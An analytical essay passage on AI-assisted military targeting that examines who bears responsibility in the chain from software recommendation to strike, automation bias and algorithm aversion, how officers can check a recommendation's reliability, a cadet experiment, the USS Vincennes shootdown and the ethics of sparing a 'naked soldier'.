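Before approving the strike, the commander in The Cove's scenario asks the legal officer to say whose standard applies and puts a question to the ally's intelligence staff. The commander is exercising judgement if a bad answer would stop the strike, but otherwise the questions are a formality.

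A commander may also sign everything because good staff have already removed the bad targets. Filler compares such a commander to the captain of an American warship, who loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep, because her job included building a crew that could act responsibly without her. So it makes sense to ask whether anyone between the sensor and the weapon would have stopped a wrong target, and at Minab nobody did. An officer who would have signed anything can't claim to have been only a clerk, because the army gave them the authority to refuse so that they would use it when necessary.

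### Where the weighing went

The reduction argument also wrongly assumes that software does the weighing. The officer who sets the score above which people are flagged chooses how much harm a mistaken strike does relative to the value of a correct one, perhaps without realising it, and the software applies that choice. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, *B* the value of striking a fighter and *H* the harm of striking a civilian by mistake. Striking is better than holding fire only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *H*/*B*. A threshold of 0.9 therefore treats a mistaken strike as nine times as bad as a correct one is good, while a threshold of 0.5 treats the harm and the value as equal.

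The formula ignores bystanders, and the law doesn't let an army pick any ratio it likes, because an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. Still, the formula shows that a number on a settings page can contain a moral judgement. Devitt makes the same point about parameters in the code, which can raise or lower how much incidental killing counts as acceptable. She also traces the choice back to the developers, because if they spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on protected sites, the system will be better at finding the targets.

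Much of Filler's case rests on the argument that as people become less able to react at the moment of attack, responsibility moves "upstream" to those who write the rules of engagement, set the limits and authorise the system's use. A commander who sets clear bounds and lets a system carry out the task within them is still responsible. Britain's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2013, in a case about the state's duty of care towards its own soldiers. In the passage Devitt quotes, the court said that it is easier to find fault with decisions about training and equipment made before deployment. The more that earlier policy constrains the person deciding in the field, the harder it is to find that person at fault.

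A defender of the reduction argument can accept all of this and suggest that an army employ a few wise people to set the limits and many obedient ones to work within them. Most officers would then still only pass on information. But the few who set the limits can't foresee every case. Filler imagines a system that has learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile and then flags ordinary farm life in the countryside. He blames the person who relied on the system's certification without considering the setting. That criticism is fair only if someone close to the case could see the difference and had the standing to act on it.

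### The case for deference

Perhaps the software is better than the officer. Suppose that over 1,000 cases a system makes 100 mistakes and an experienced officer, working alone, makes 200. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 260 cases, and the system will be right in 180 of them. An officer who overrules the system at every disagreement doubles the number of mistakes. On these figures, good character may mean deferring to the system. Pilots in cloud learn to trust their instruments over their own sense of balance, which takes humility and discipline.

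Filler partly agrees with a related argument, that fear, fatigue, anger and revenge lead people to break the laws of war and that machines have none of these. A commander who refuses a more precise AI system to feel morally safe may be accepting avoidable deaths. Devitt cites an analysis by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. It identified four ways AI might help: warning that civilians have moved into the area, detecting that the scene has changed since the collateral damage estimate, identifying that the force is following the wrong vehicle, and recognising protective symbols such as those on hospitals. An officer who dismissed such a warning out of pride in their own eyesight would be showing a vice.

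Filler replies that the argument mistakes "consistency for morality", since a machine that never seeks revenge can't recognise mercy either. This doesn't really answer the argument, because the family in the farmhouse gains little from an officer's capacity for mercy if the officer's mistakes are more likely to kill them, and a defender of deference needn't claim that the software is moral. The better replies question what can be concluded from the numbers.

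An officer can defer to the system in some disagreements and overrule it in others. Suppose that in 60 of the 260 disagreements the officer has evidence that the system lacked, such as a live video, and is right in 50 of them. Overruling the system only in those 60 cases prevents 50 mistakes and adds 10, so total mistakes fall from 100 to 60. That is fewer than either the system or the officer would make alone, provided that the officer can identify those 60 cases.

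The two kinds of mistake also differ in how bad they are. Assume that half of the 1,000 candidates are lawful targets and that errors are equally common in both directions. When the system recommends a strike and the officer disagrees, the chance that the target is unlawful is about 31 per cent. If a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the officer should refuse whenever that chance is above 10 per cent. In this example, the officer should therefore refuse, even though the system is more reliable and probably right. When the system advises against a strike and the officer wants to go ahead, the same ratio favours deferring to the system, so deference is much easier to justify in that case.

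Programming all of this and treating the officer's "no" as one more input would turn the officer into a kind of sensor, which is about as far as the role can be reduced. Even then, accuracy, speed and discipline would not be enough, because the officer's answer is useful only if it is independent. An officer who copies the software, or guesses what the commander wants to hear, contributes nothing, so the role also requires attentiveness, honesty and some courage.

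It's also hard to establish that a system makes fewer mistakes, and results from one region may not hold in another. Officers' mistakes also tend to vary from person to person, whereas a flaw in one model can recur wherever an army uses that model. Devitt sees little to worry about when a recommendation matches an expert's intuition, but when it doesn't, the expert must either follow it without knowing why or reject it and risk a worse outcome. She warns that language models may make this harder, because their fluent explanations are easy to accept whatever the model's limits.

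An officer who defers because the system has done well in similar conditions, and who would stop if its performance got worse, is still exercising judgement, unlike one who defers because the explanation reads well. The case for deference therefore justifies less discretion over individual targets, but only if someone has measured how the system performs and the officer knows that they have.

### When relays and ratifiers are responsible

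Devitt holds that people deserve blame for a harmful decision only if they knew the situation they were deciding in, were able to intervene and had real freedom to choose. Someone misinformed by others isn't to blame unless they kept themselves ignorant. In practice, blaming an officer therefore requires that they had knowledge, control, time and the authority to refuse. Time is a separate condition because an officer who formally has the other three can lose them when there are only ninety seconds to decide.

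Few relays meet these conditions for the whole strike, but they can meet them for their own part in it. The targeting officer who writes "launcher" while knowing that the image is ambiguous is responsible for that word. The artillery targeter would deserve more blame for accepting a bad target if he could have found out why the system had flagged it and didn't try. A commander who ratifies a strike is responsible for approving it and, if there was time to ask, for relying on a file nobody had verified. The officer who sets the threshold is furthest from the explosion but often meets all four conditions best, with weeks to decide and error rates to study.

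The public tends to blame the human operator rather than the technology. Elish (2019) takes the title of *Moral Crumple Zones* from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank and were misled because that tank stayed full. Managers had also tolerated a recurring fault in the filters for weeks. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information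 because of other people's decisions.

Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, is closer to the officer's situation. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly as long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. An army that certified its targeting software on the condition that a human approves every strike would put its officers in the same position.

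Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer got most of the blame. Elish points out that the cases became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault in the software. Her examples suggest that operators are most likely to be blamed soon after a widely publicised accident. But they are a handful of well-known cases and concern public perceptions of blame, so they don't establish how often operators are blamed or how a court would rule.

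Devitt applies Elish's idea to the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined personnel with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but the charity never learned who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. Devitt interprets this as people taking the blame for a failed system. The example is weaker than it seems because those disciplined included a general as well as the aircrew and the troops on the ground. The attack also predates Project Maven, so it can show how an army distributes blame but not how AI changes that.

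Atrocities are usually blamed on bad apples, who kill civilians deliberately, or mad ones, who have lost control. Devitt's title refers to these explanations, and she adds a third kind, the "cooked" apples, who are decent people whom an army puts in a position where they can't act on their own judgement and then blames, or leaves to blame themselves.

### Where these accounts disagree

The Forge, an Australian defence website, warns of a "responsibility gap", in which software contributes to a wrongful death and nobody seems clearly accountable. Filler denies that AI creates one. He argues that responsibility follows authority, and that if nobody answers for a death, an institution either arranged things that way or neglected to prevent it. He adds that human judgement under stress has always been opaque, and that software that logs its data may make it easier to hold a commander to account.

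Filler and Devitt disagree more sharply about ignorance. The commander at 0247 has never met the analysts who built the file and can't audit the ally's model. Under Devitt's conditions, which would often excuse unexamined ignorance, that commander may not be blameworthy if the strike turns out to be wrong. Filler holds that a commander who can't explain when a system is reliable hasn't earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

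Some of this disagreement comes from using one word for both having to answer for an outcome and being morally to blame for it. The captain who was asleep must answer for the collision, and the navy may take away her command, even if nobody thinks she is a bad person. Devitt is mostly concerned with moral blame. But Filler also calls commanders "morally culpable" when they authorise a system that they can't reliably understand, so the disagreement is about more than wording. It depends on whether the commander had a real chance to learn about the system beforehand or to decline to use it. If the army supplied the ally's software, offered no training and wrote no procedure, Devitt's view is fairer to the commander, and Filler's criticism applies more to whoever arranged the deployment.

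Filler wants developers to answer for design flaws they could have foreseen, operators for judging the context, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions around it. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it has no obvious place for the headquarters officer who forwards a recommendation and neither operates the system nor authorises the strike. That omission matters because each person in a long chain can come to see their part as merely technical, a danger Filler himself describes.

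### Feeling responsible

Kuennen points out that an officer can be responsible without feeling responsible, and argues that moral sensitivity, motivation and character depend partly on the feeling. A commander who attributes the strike to the software has less reason to examine the farmhouse carefully.

Laboratory studies suggest that a place in a hierarchy weakens this feeling. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) let participants earn small sums by ordering painful electric shocks to another person. Participants decided freely as commanders and passed on the experimenter's order as intermediaries. Brain activity associated with empathy was similar in both roles, and lower than in people from an earlier study who had pressed the button themselves. In a second experiment, commanders and intermediaries also had a similar sense of agency, the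 feeling of causing an act. The researchers measured it by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, which seems shorter to those who feel more in control.

If this holds for officers, the commander who approves a recommendation has no psychological advantage over the staff officer who passes it on, because both are one step removed from the harm. The evidence is thin, though. Only 23 people contributed usable brain scans, and the researchers excluded 12 others for giving too few shocks, which probably removed some of the most reluctant participants. The study found no difference, but so small a sample could have missed one. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders*, had earlier found that coercive orders reduced the sense of agency of both those who received them and those who gave them. This suggests that the feeling of responsibility doesn't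 simply pass to the person in charge.

*Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* comes closer to the officer's job. In the preprint, cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to civilians. According to the published version (2025), the cadets reported less responsibility when they interacted with either of two AI systems, but their implicit sense of agency was higher in the morally difficult situations. People's reports of their responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly they feel that an act is their own doing.

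Good character may not protect against the temptation to hand responsibility to a machine. In the experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people divided money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who did so gave significantly less. More generous people were also more likely to involve the AI, presumably because behaving selfishly in person would have troubled them more. The smaller transfers are therefore hard to explain as the result of selfish people choosing the AI. Dividing money is very different from approving a strike, but the result gives armies reason to doubt that recruiting conscientious people will solve the problem.

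Devitt describes the right attitude as a mean, in Aristotle's sense, between moral disengagement and moral injury. A morally disengaged officer feels no responsibility. Moral injury is the lasting distress of someone who feels they have betrayed their own values, and who often takes on more blame than they deserve. She suggests that software could limit how much disturbing footage each person sees, or divide it among a team. Filler is warier of sparing people this burden, because he thinks that guilt and hesitation restrain violence and that an army that removes them makes killing feel like routine work.

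An army could follow both at different stages. Before a strike, the footage of the farmhouse is evidence, and an officer who doesn't see it knows less about what they are approving. After the strike, one trained analyst can assess the damage without everyone in the room watching, as long as the commander still learns who was inside.

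## Checking a recommendation

Asking whether anyone has verified a file achieves little unless someone on the commander's staff knows how to check the software's work. Automation bias leads officers to approve recommendations they should have rejected, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject advice that was good enough to follow. Officers who avoid both have calibrated trust: they rely on a system as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. The same software may deserve a lot of trust in one place and almost none in another.

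### What there is to check

To interpret a flag, an officer needs to know the software's error rates and roughly how common the targets are. Suppose the software that flagged the truck by the farmhouse marks 95 per cent of rocket launchers and also, wrongly, 5 per cent of ordinary trucks. In a district where one truck in five is a launcher, 10,000 trucks include 2,000 launchers. The software marks 1,900 of them and 400 ordinary trucks, so about 83 per cent of the marked trucks are launchers. In a district where only one truck in a hundred is a launcher, it marks 95 launchers and 495 ordinary trucks, so only about 16 per cent of the marked trucks are launchers. An officer who assumed that any marked truck was 95 per cent likely to be a launcher would overestimate the likelihood in both districts.

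Error rates come from tests, so they depend on where and how the developers ran those tests. Software that did well on bare desert roads may do badly where farmers cover their trucks with tarpaulins. A perfect score on 20 test cases is also weak evidence, because a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of getting all 20 right (0.9²⁰).

A confidence score of 0.9 can be read as a probability only if about nine in ten recommendations with that score turn out to be correct. Staff have to check this by comparing past scores with what was really there. If only 140 of 200 recommendations that scored about 0.9 were correct, they should treat 0.9 as 0.7. They should also ask what the score refers to, because a vehicle can score 0.9 for being a type that can carry rockets even when the software has no information about whether it is carrying them now.

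The most useful evidence comes from a source that could have disagreed with the software. Suppose the score does mean a 90 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher, or odds of 9 to 1, and that scouts report seeing rockets on 80 per cent of launchers and 10 per cent of ordinary trucks. A report of rockets is then eight times as likely if the truck is a launcher, so it raises the odds to 72 to 1, or almost 99 per cent. If the scout looks and sees no rockets, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. But a summary that an analyst wrote after reading the software's output would probably contain the word "launcher" whether or not the truck was one. The odds then stay at 9 to 1, however many such summaries are in the file.

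*Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) gives the example of the US Naval Academy, which dropped celestial navigation from its required courses and later brought it back. One reason was that officers who can find their position from the stars have a backup if GPS fails. They can also tell when GPS gives the wrong position.

Missing data is harder to notice than wrong data. The entry "no civilians observed" could mean that a camera watched the farmhouse all day or that no camera was there. At Minab, anyone who read only the targeting database would have missed the analyst's remark about the site. A reviewer has to know what a complete file contains, such as the date of each image, the hours of coverage and the name of whoever last examined the site, and check whether anything is missing.

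Automated aids seem to make people worse at checking recommendations. French and Lindsay describe a flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while people without the aid noticed 97 per cent. In a small NASA experiment from 1992, a checklist linked to automatic sensors advised crews to shut down the first engine, although the ordinary instruments indicated worse damage to the second. Three-quarters of the crews with this checklist shut down the first engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the automated checklist had discussed less information before acting.

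### Humility and diligence

Officers may know how to check a recommendation and still not do it. Two virtues make it more likely that they will. The first is intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one may be wrong and to look for evidence that would show it. An officer who is overconfident in their own eyesight lacks this humility. So does an officer who defers to the software without knowing its error rate, because they are overconfident in the machine, even if deferring looks humble.

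Diligence means checking each recommendation properly, even when the work is dull and the last forty were fine. French and Lindsay compare it to an infantry soldier's duty to make sure that a rifle works. Like other virtues in Aristotle's scheme, diligence lies between too little and too much. An officer can carelessly skip the video, or can take so long seeking a fifth source that the launcher fires on a town before the check is finished.

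### Cadets and civilians at the same task

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers accept bad advice from an AI more readily than civilians do. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take part in a survey experiment, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. The civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

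Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by comparing its tail, wing tips and wing taper with a guide. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In the last five rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

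After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, had either completed "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers assigned the conditions at random.

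The study measured errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves. The adjusted probabilities in the last row come from a regression that accounts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
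| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted probabilities don't overlap, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust is better calibrated, but that whatever protects them from automation bias doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

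### What the percentages count

The two pairs of error rates differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are estimates for only the trials in which the advice was wrong, so they are a better guide to what happens when a system makes a mistake.

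The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues count someone as following advice only if that person switched answers to match it. They write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals don't fit this. The 236 cadets made 1,180 judgements in the easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or about 519 trials. The published total is 516, so it seems to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the cadet and the AI disagreed. If so, a cadet who answered "enemy", learned that the AI agreed and sensibly kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

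The size of the aversion figure supports this interpretation. If the advice was right in 258 of the 516 trials, the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258, or 89 per cent. If all 229 were refusals of good advice, the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 89 per cent of these trials. In practice they had been right 77 per cent of the time, so in most of the trials counted as "aversion", the cadets' first answer must have already matched the advice.

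A rough correction is to assume that participants' first answers in the easier rounds were right as often as in practice. On that assumption, cadets began with a wrong answer in about 59 of the trials with good advice and switched in about 29, so they refused good advice about half the time. Civilians began with a wrong answer in about 382 and switched in 78, so they refused it about four times in five. These estimates are crude because time pressure probably made the real rounds harder than practice, but they suggest that cadets may be less averse to algorithms than civilians. The researchers had predicted this but abandoned the idea because of their figures.

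### How much the experiment can tell an army

The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take the advice of a well-tested AI, so the groups may have differed partly because the cadets could do the task and didn't need help. There is still a difference after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

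Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as justified confidence. Testing is a good reason for trust in real life, but in the experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the one in training, and the participants had no way of knowing this. The cadets showed that they take a system's testing into account, but an officer also needs to find out whether the system is as reliable as its testing suggests.

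West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the result, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, since 33 of the 236 got both quiz questions right, compared with only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people in the original study. Yet in the regression, background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. The academy may instead admit careful people, or the cadets may have taken a course exercise more seriously than civilians took an anonymous survey.

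Another weakness is that the samples were collected three years apart, and AI chatbots became common in that time. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft from its wings doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but people's willingness to believe an AI's identification could well have changed.

The participants were cadets, not yet officers, and no one could die in the exercise. They also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas a targeting screen usually shows the software's answer first. The experiment may therefore understate how common over-reliance is. It also couldn't test whether people overlook what the software omits, which was the problem in Skitka's simulator. And if an army's procedures call for more trust in a system than it deserves, the fault lies with the procedures, as Kahn and colleagues point out, even if every operator judges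 the system's reliability correctly.

### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger study of about 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to trust it most, because a little knowledge can make people overconfident (the Dunning-Kruger effect). The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

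Switching to the AI's answer wasn't always a mistake, since the AI was right about half the time. The curve shows how easily an AI could change people's minds, and the 16 per cent at the top end, where there were few people, may reflect good judgement or stubbornness. The study is still a reason for armies to be careful with short introductory courses, which could make officers trust AI more without making them better at checking it. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people, so someone would have to test the same officers before and after a course to find out whether it has this effect.

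Horowitz and Kahn's later work with the cadets suggests that military personnel may identify aircraft differently from the public. They had also argued earlier that the public was a fair substitute for military personnel, because there was no reason to expect such a difference.

Surveys of military attitudes also find cautious interest in AI. Kahn and colleagues cite two studies by Paul Lushenko, one of American cadets (with Robert Sparrow, 2024) and one within the US military (2025). The respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of how the military should use and oversee it. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about the benefits of AI but more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while many more civilians agreed than disagreed. The artillery targeter was once sceptical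 too, so opinions like these don't guarantee careful checking.

### What happens when there is less time

Even a well-calibrated officer needs time to check recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer lets through 10 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 20 per cent of the right ones. A hurried reviewer lets through 60 per cent of the wrong ones but rejects only 5 per cent of the right ones.

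| | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Total approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Hurried review | 855 | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |
| Careful review | 720 | 10 | 730 | 1.4% |

A headquarters that judged reviewers by the number of targets they approved would prefer the hurried reviewer. Careful review gives up 135 more lawful targets to avoid 50 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a correct strike does good. The confidence threshold of 0.9 discussed earlier assumes that it does nine times as much.

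Ten reviewers working ten hours each have 6,000 minutes between them, or 6 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations. If the system starts to produce 5,000 a day, the reported capacity of Maven, each recommendation gets 1.2 minutes. Suppose this turns careful reviewers into hurried ones. If the same proportion of recommendations is wrong, they would now approve 300 wrong targets a day instead of 10, so five times as many recommendations would lead to thirty times as many mistakes.

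A commander could prevent this by employing 50 reviewers, or by having the ten reviewers examine 1,000 recommendations properly and leave the other 4,000 unapproved. Under the second plan, the reviewers would still approve 730 targets, 10 of them wrong, and the commander would have to be willing to let most of the list wait.

A second reviewer helps only if they check the target themselves. One hurried reviewer would let through 60 of the 100 wrong targets, and a second, equally hurried but making independent mistakes, would let through 60 per cent of those, or 36. If the second assumes that the first has already checked, all 60 still get through.

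### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and controls the ship's missiles. Writers on military AI often cite the case, but they disagree about what went wrong. Kahn and colleagues say Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output, which would be algorithm aversion. French and Lindsay say Aegis misidentified the airliner as an F-14 fighter and nobody disagreed with the computer, which would be automation bias.

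In his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had never been able to identify types of aircraft and that this was a matter for human judgement. Aegis therefore gave the crew no identification, so the report doesn't support the version in which they accepted one or the version in which they rejected one.

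Aegis provided accurate data. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily and at 13,500 feet when the first missile hit. They also show that the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers radar signals with a code, sent only a type of code that civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can use it too, so the code didn't prove that the aircraft was civilian, but nothing in the recordings indicated that it was an F-14.

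The F-14 label came from a crew member who saw a military code on a separate display. He had left the display's range setting on the airport at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it. The airport served both military and civilian aircraft, so the code probably came from a military plane on the ground there. He announced a possible F-14, and most of the control room accepted it.

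Another crew member then began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence had the altitude on a display directly in front of him, but he passed on the report without looking. He later said that he trusted the people he worked with and "had no reason to doubt them". Three others supported the report of a descent, though Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

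The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported at the time that the crew had misinterpreted data from Aegis, which is closer to the findings than later accounts are. The crew relied too little on accurate data, which is the opposite of automation bias. The investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if he had used the system's data alone. The officers trusted one another and didn't look at the screen, but the inquiry found no sign that anyone distrusted the machine, as the term "algorithm aversion" would imply.

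Senior officers disagreed about whether to blame anyone for not looking. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, issued the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to make sure that his information was accurate. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, arguing that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, and the defense secretary agreed. Crowe was right that officers can't check everything, but this check required only a glance at a number, and the report could have decided whether the captain fired. Crowe also recommended that officers confirm such reports in future, so he and Crist disagreed more about blame than about what a good officer should do.

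The American military was investigating one of its own ships, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, so the inquiry's judgements about fault deserve some caution. Its account of the altitude is more reliable, because it rests on recorded data and on testimony from another ship, the USS Sides. The inquiry also found that the large screens used by the captain and his advisers could not display altitude as it changed, so they had to read it from a smaller display or rely on someone to report it.

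### Planted errors, feedback and options

The investigators suggested that some drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes and close to simulated enemies. An army could also mix the false targets suggested earlier for exercises into its everyday recommendations. Airports already do this with X-ray screeners, sometimes showing them an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag.

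Planting errors gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Planted errors would restore some of that variation, even when the system rarely fails. They also let an army estimate what share of real errors its reviewers miss. If a reviewer approves 5 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is that they miss about 10 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be twice that.

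The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Planting a tractor labelled as a tank would train reviewers to catch a mistake that doesn't happen in practice. A school with an old military classification and a recent photograph two clicks away would be a much better test. In live operations, the software would also have to block any planted target that a reviewer approved.

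Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Participants in the aircraft experiment found out at once whether each practice answer was right, but a targeting officer may never learn what was in the truck. Feedback should cover refusals as well as approvals, because an officer who hears only about mistaken strikes will learn to refuse more without learning how often those refusals were wrong. It also has to come from people who didn't build the original file, because those who did may be inclined to identify a farmer's wrecked truck as a destroyed launcher.

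Screen design can also help. Another review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An army could encourage independent verification by copying the experiment and having reviewers record their own identification before they see the software's. This would slow reviewers down, so the army might reserve it for targets near homes or for a random sample.

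French and Lindsay propose a larger change, in which AI generates options for officers and never presents only one course of action, because a single recommendation becomes "the voice of authority". They hope a list would also help people under stress who wrongly believe they have only two choices. The software could set out the advantages and disadvantages of each option, remind troops of the rules of engagement and point out facts they may have missed. One of French and Lindsay's examples is from Haditha, Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. The marines failed to notice that a car was riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. French and Lindsay imagine a system that would have alerted them that the car wasn't carrying a heavy load.

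They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience as evidence that a second voice can help. People in those experiments were more likely to defy a harmful authority when someone else questioned it. It isn't clear that a list of options would work the same way, because an officer looking at three ways to attack the same truck hears no objection to attacking it. All three options also depend on the same identification, so if the truck is carrying melons, all three are wrong. Officers may also just take the top option. Even the message about the car's load would need checking, although an error that leads marines to hold their fire is usually less harmful than one that leads them to shoot.

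The proposal would better help officers check recommendations if the list had to include different explanations of the evidence as well as different actions. For the truck, the software could display "rocket launcher" and "farm vehicle" side by side, with the evidence for each and the observation most likely to show which it is. One of the actions would then be to send a drone for a closer look before anyone decides on a strike.

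## Judging what the recommendation leaves out

Suppose the drone takes its closer look and the camera shows rockets under the tarpaulin. The software was right, the staff have checked it, and the truck is a lawful target. The commander still has to decide whether to strike now, strike later, use a smaller bomb or leave the truck alone. Wood and Rebera argue that such decisions can depend on details that no targeting system takes into account. A system may correctly identify enemy fighters, whom the law allows soldiers to kill, but miss something about the scene that would make a good officer hesitate.

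### The naked soldier

The main example is the "naked soldier", a lawful target who happens to be bathing, resting or doing something else unrelated to fighting. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer drew the idea from five soldiers' accounts of having an enemy in their sights and not wanting to shoot.

Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath about 700 yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. Wilfred Owen's unit held its fire when a lone German ran towards it, because he looked too funny to shoot, and took him prisoner. George Orwell, in the Spanish Civil War, spared a man running along a trench holding up his trousers, who seemed to him "visibly a fellow-creature". At Anzio in the Second World War, Raleigh Trevelyan saw a German wandering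 about at sunrise and told his companion just to scare him away. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant, watched an Austrian officer light a cigarette and wanted one himself. Lussu knew it was his duty to fire, but he asked his corporal whether he would do it instead, and the corporal refused too.

In Walzer's view, soldiers belong to a class of people who train to fight and must fight when ordered, so the enemy may attack them at any time unless they are wounded or captured. The Germans and the Austrian therefore didn't regain a right to life by undressing or smoking. Sparing them is a kindness, because the rules permit a soldier to attack. In *Battlefield Mercy*, Renic (2019) calls such acts supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. He objects that debates about conduct in battle leave them out by asking only whether soldiers obeyed or broke the rules. According to *New Publication*,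 a notice from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, his article traces mercy mainly to empathy, self-reflection and the target's vulnerability.

A system that marked Graves's bather as an enemy soldier would have made no mistake, so checking its identification would give an officer no reason to hold fire. Compassion makes an officer see a man having a bath and want to spare him. The officer also needs practical wisdom to judge how much the bath should count, given that the man may be back at a machine gun within the hour. Restraint means holding fire even though the rules permit the shot and the task is nearly finished. Graves seems to have felt some compassion, but he relayed the decision to his sergeant and did not stay to watch, so his reluctance made no difference to the German.

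### Whether mercy is a mistake

One of Trevelyan's sergeants complained that the German would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. In *Spare Not a Naked Soldier*, Zając develops this objection into a general case against sparing naked soldiers. He is replying to Daniel Restrepo, who argued in 2020 that they should be spared and that the spirit of the law already protects them.

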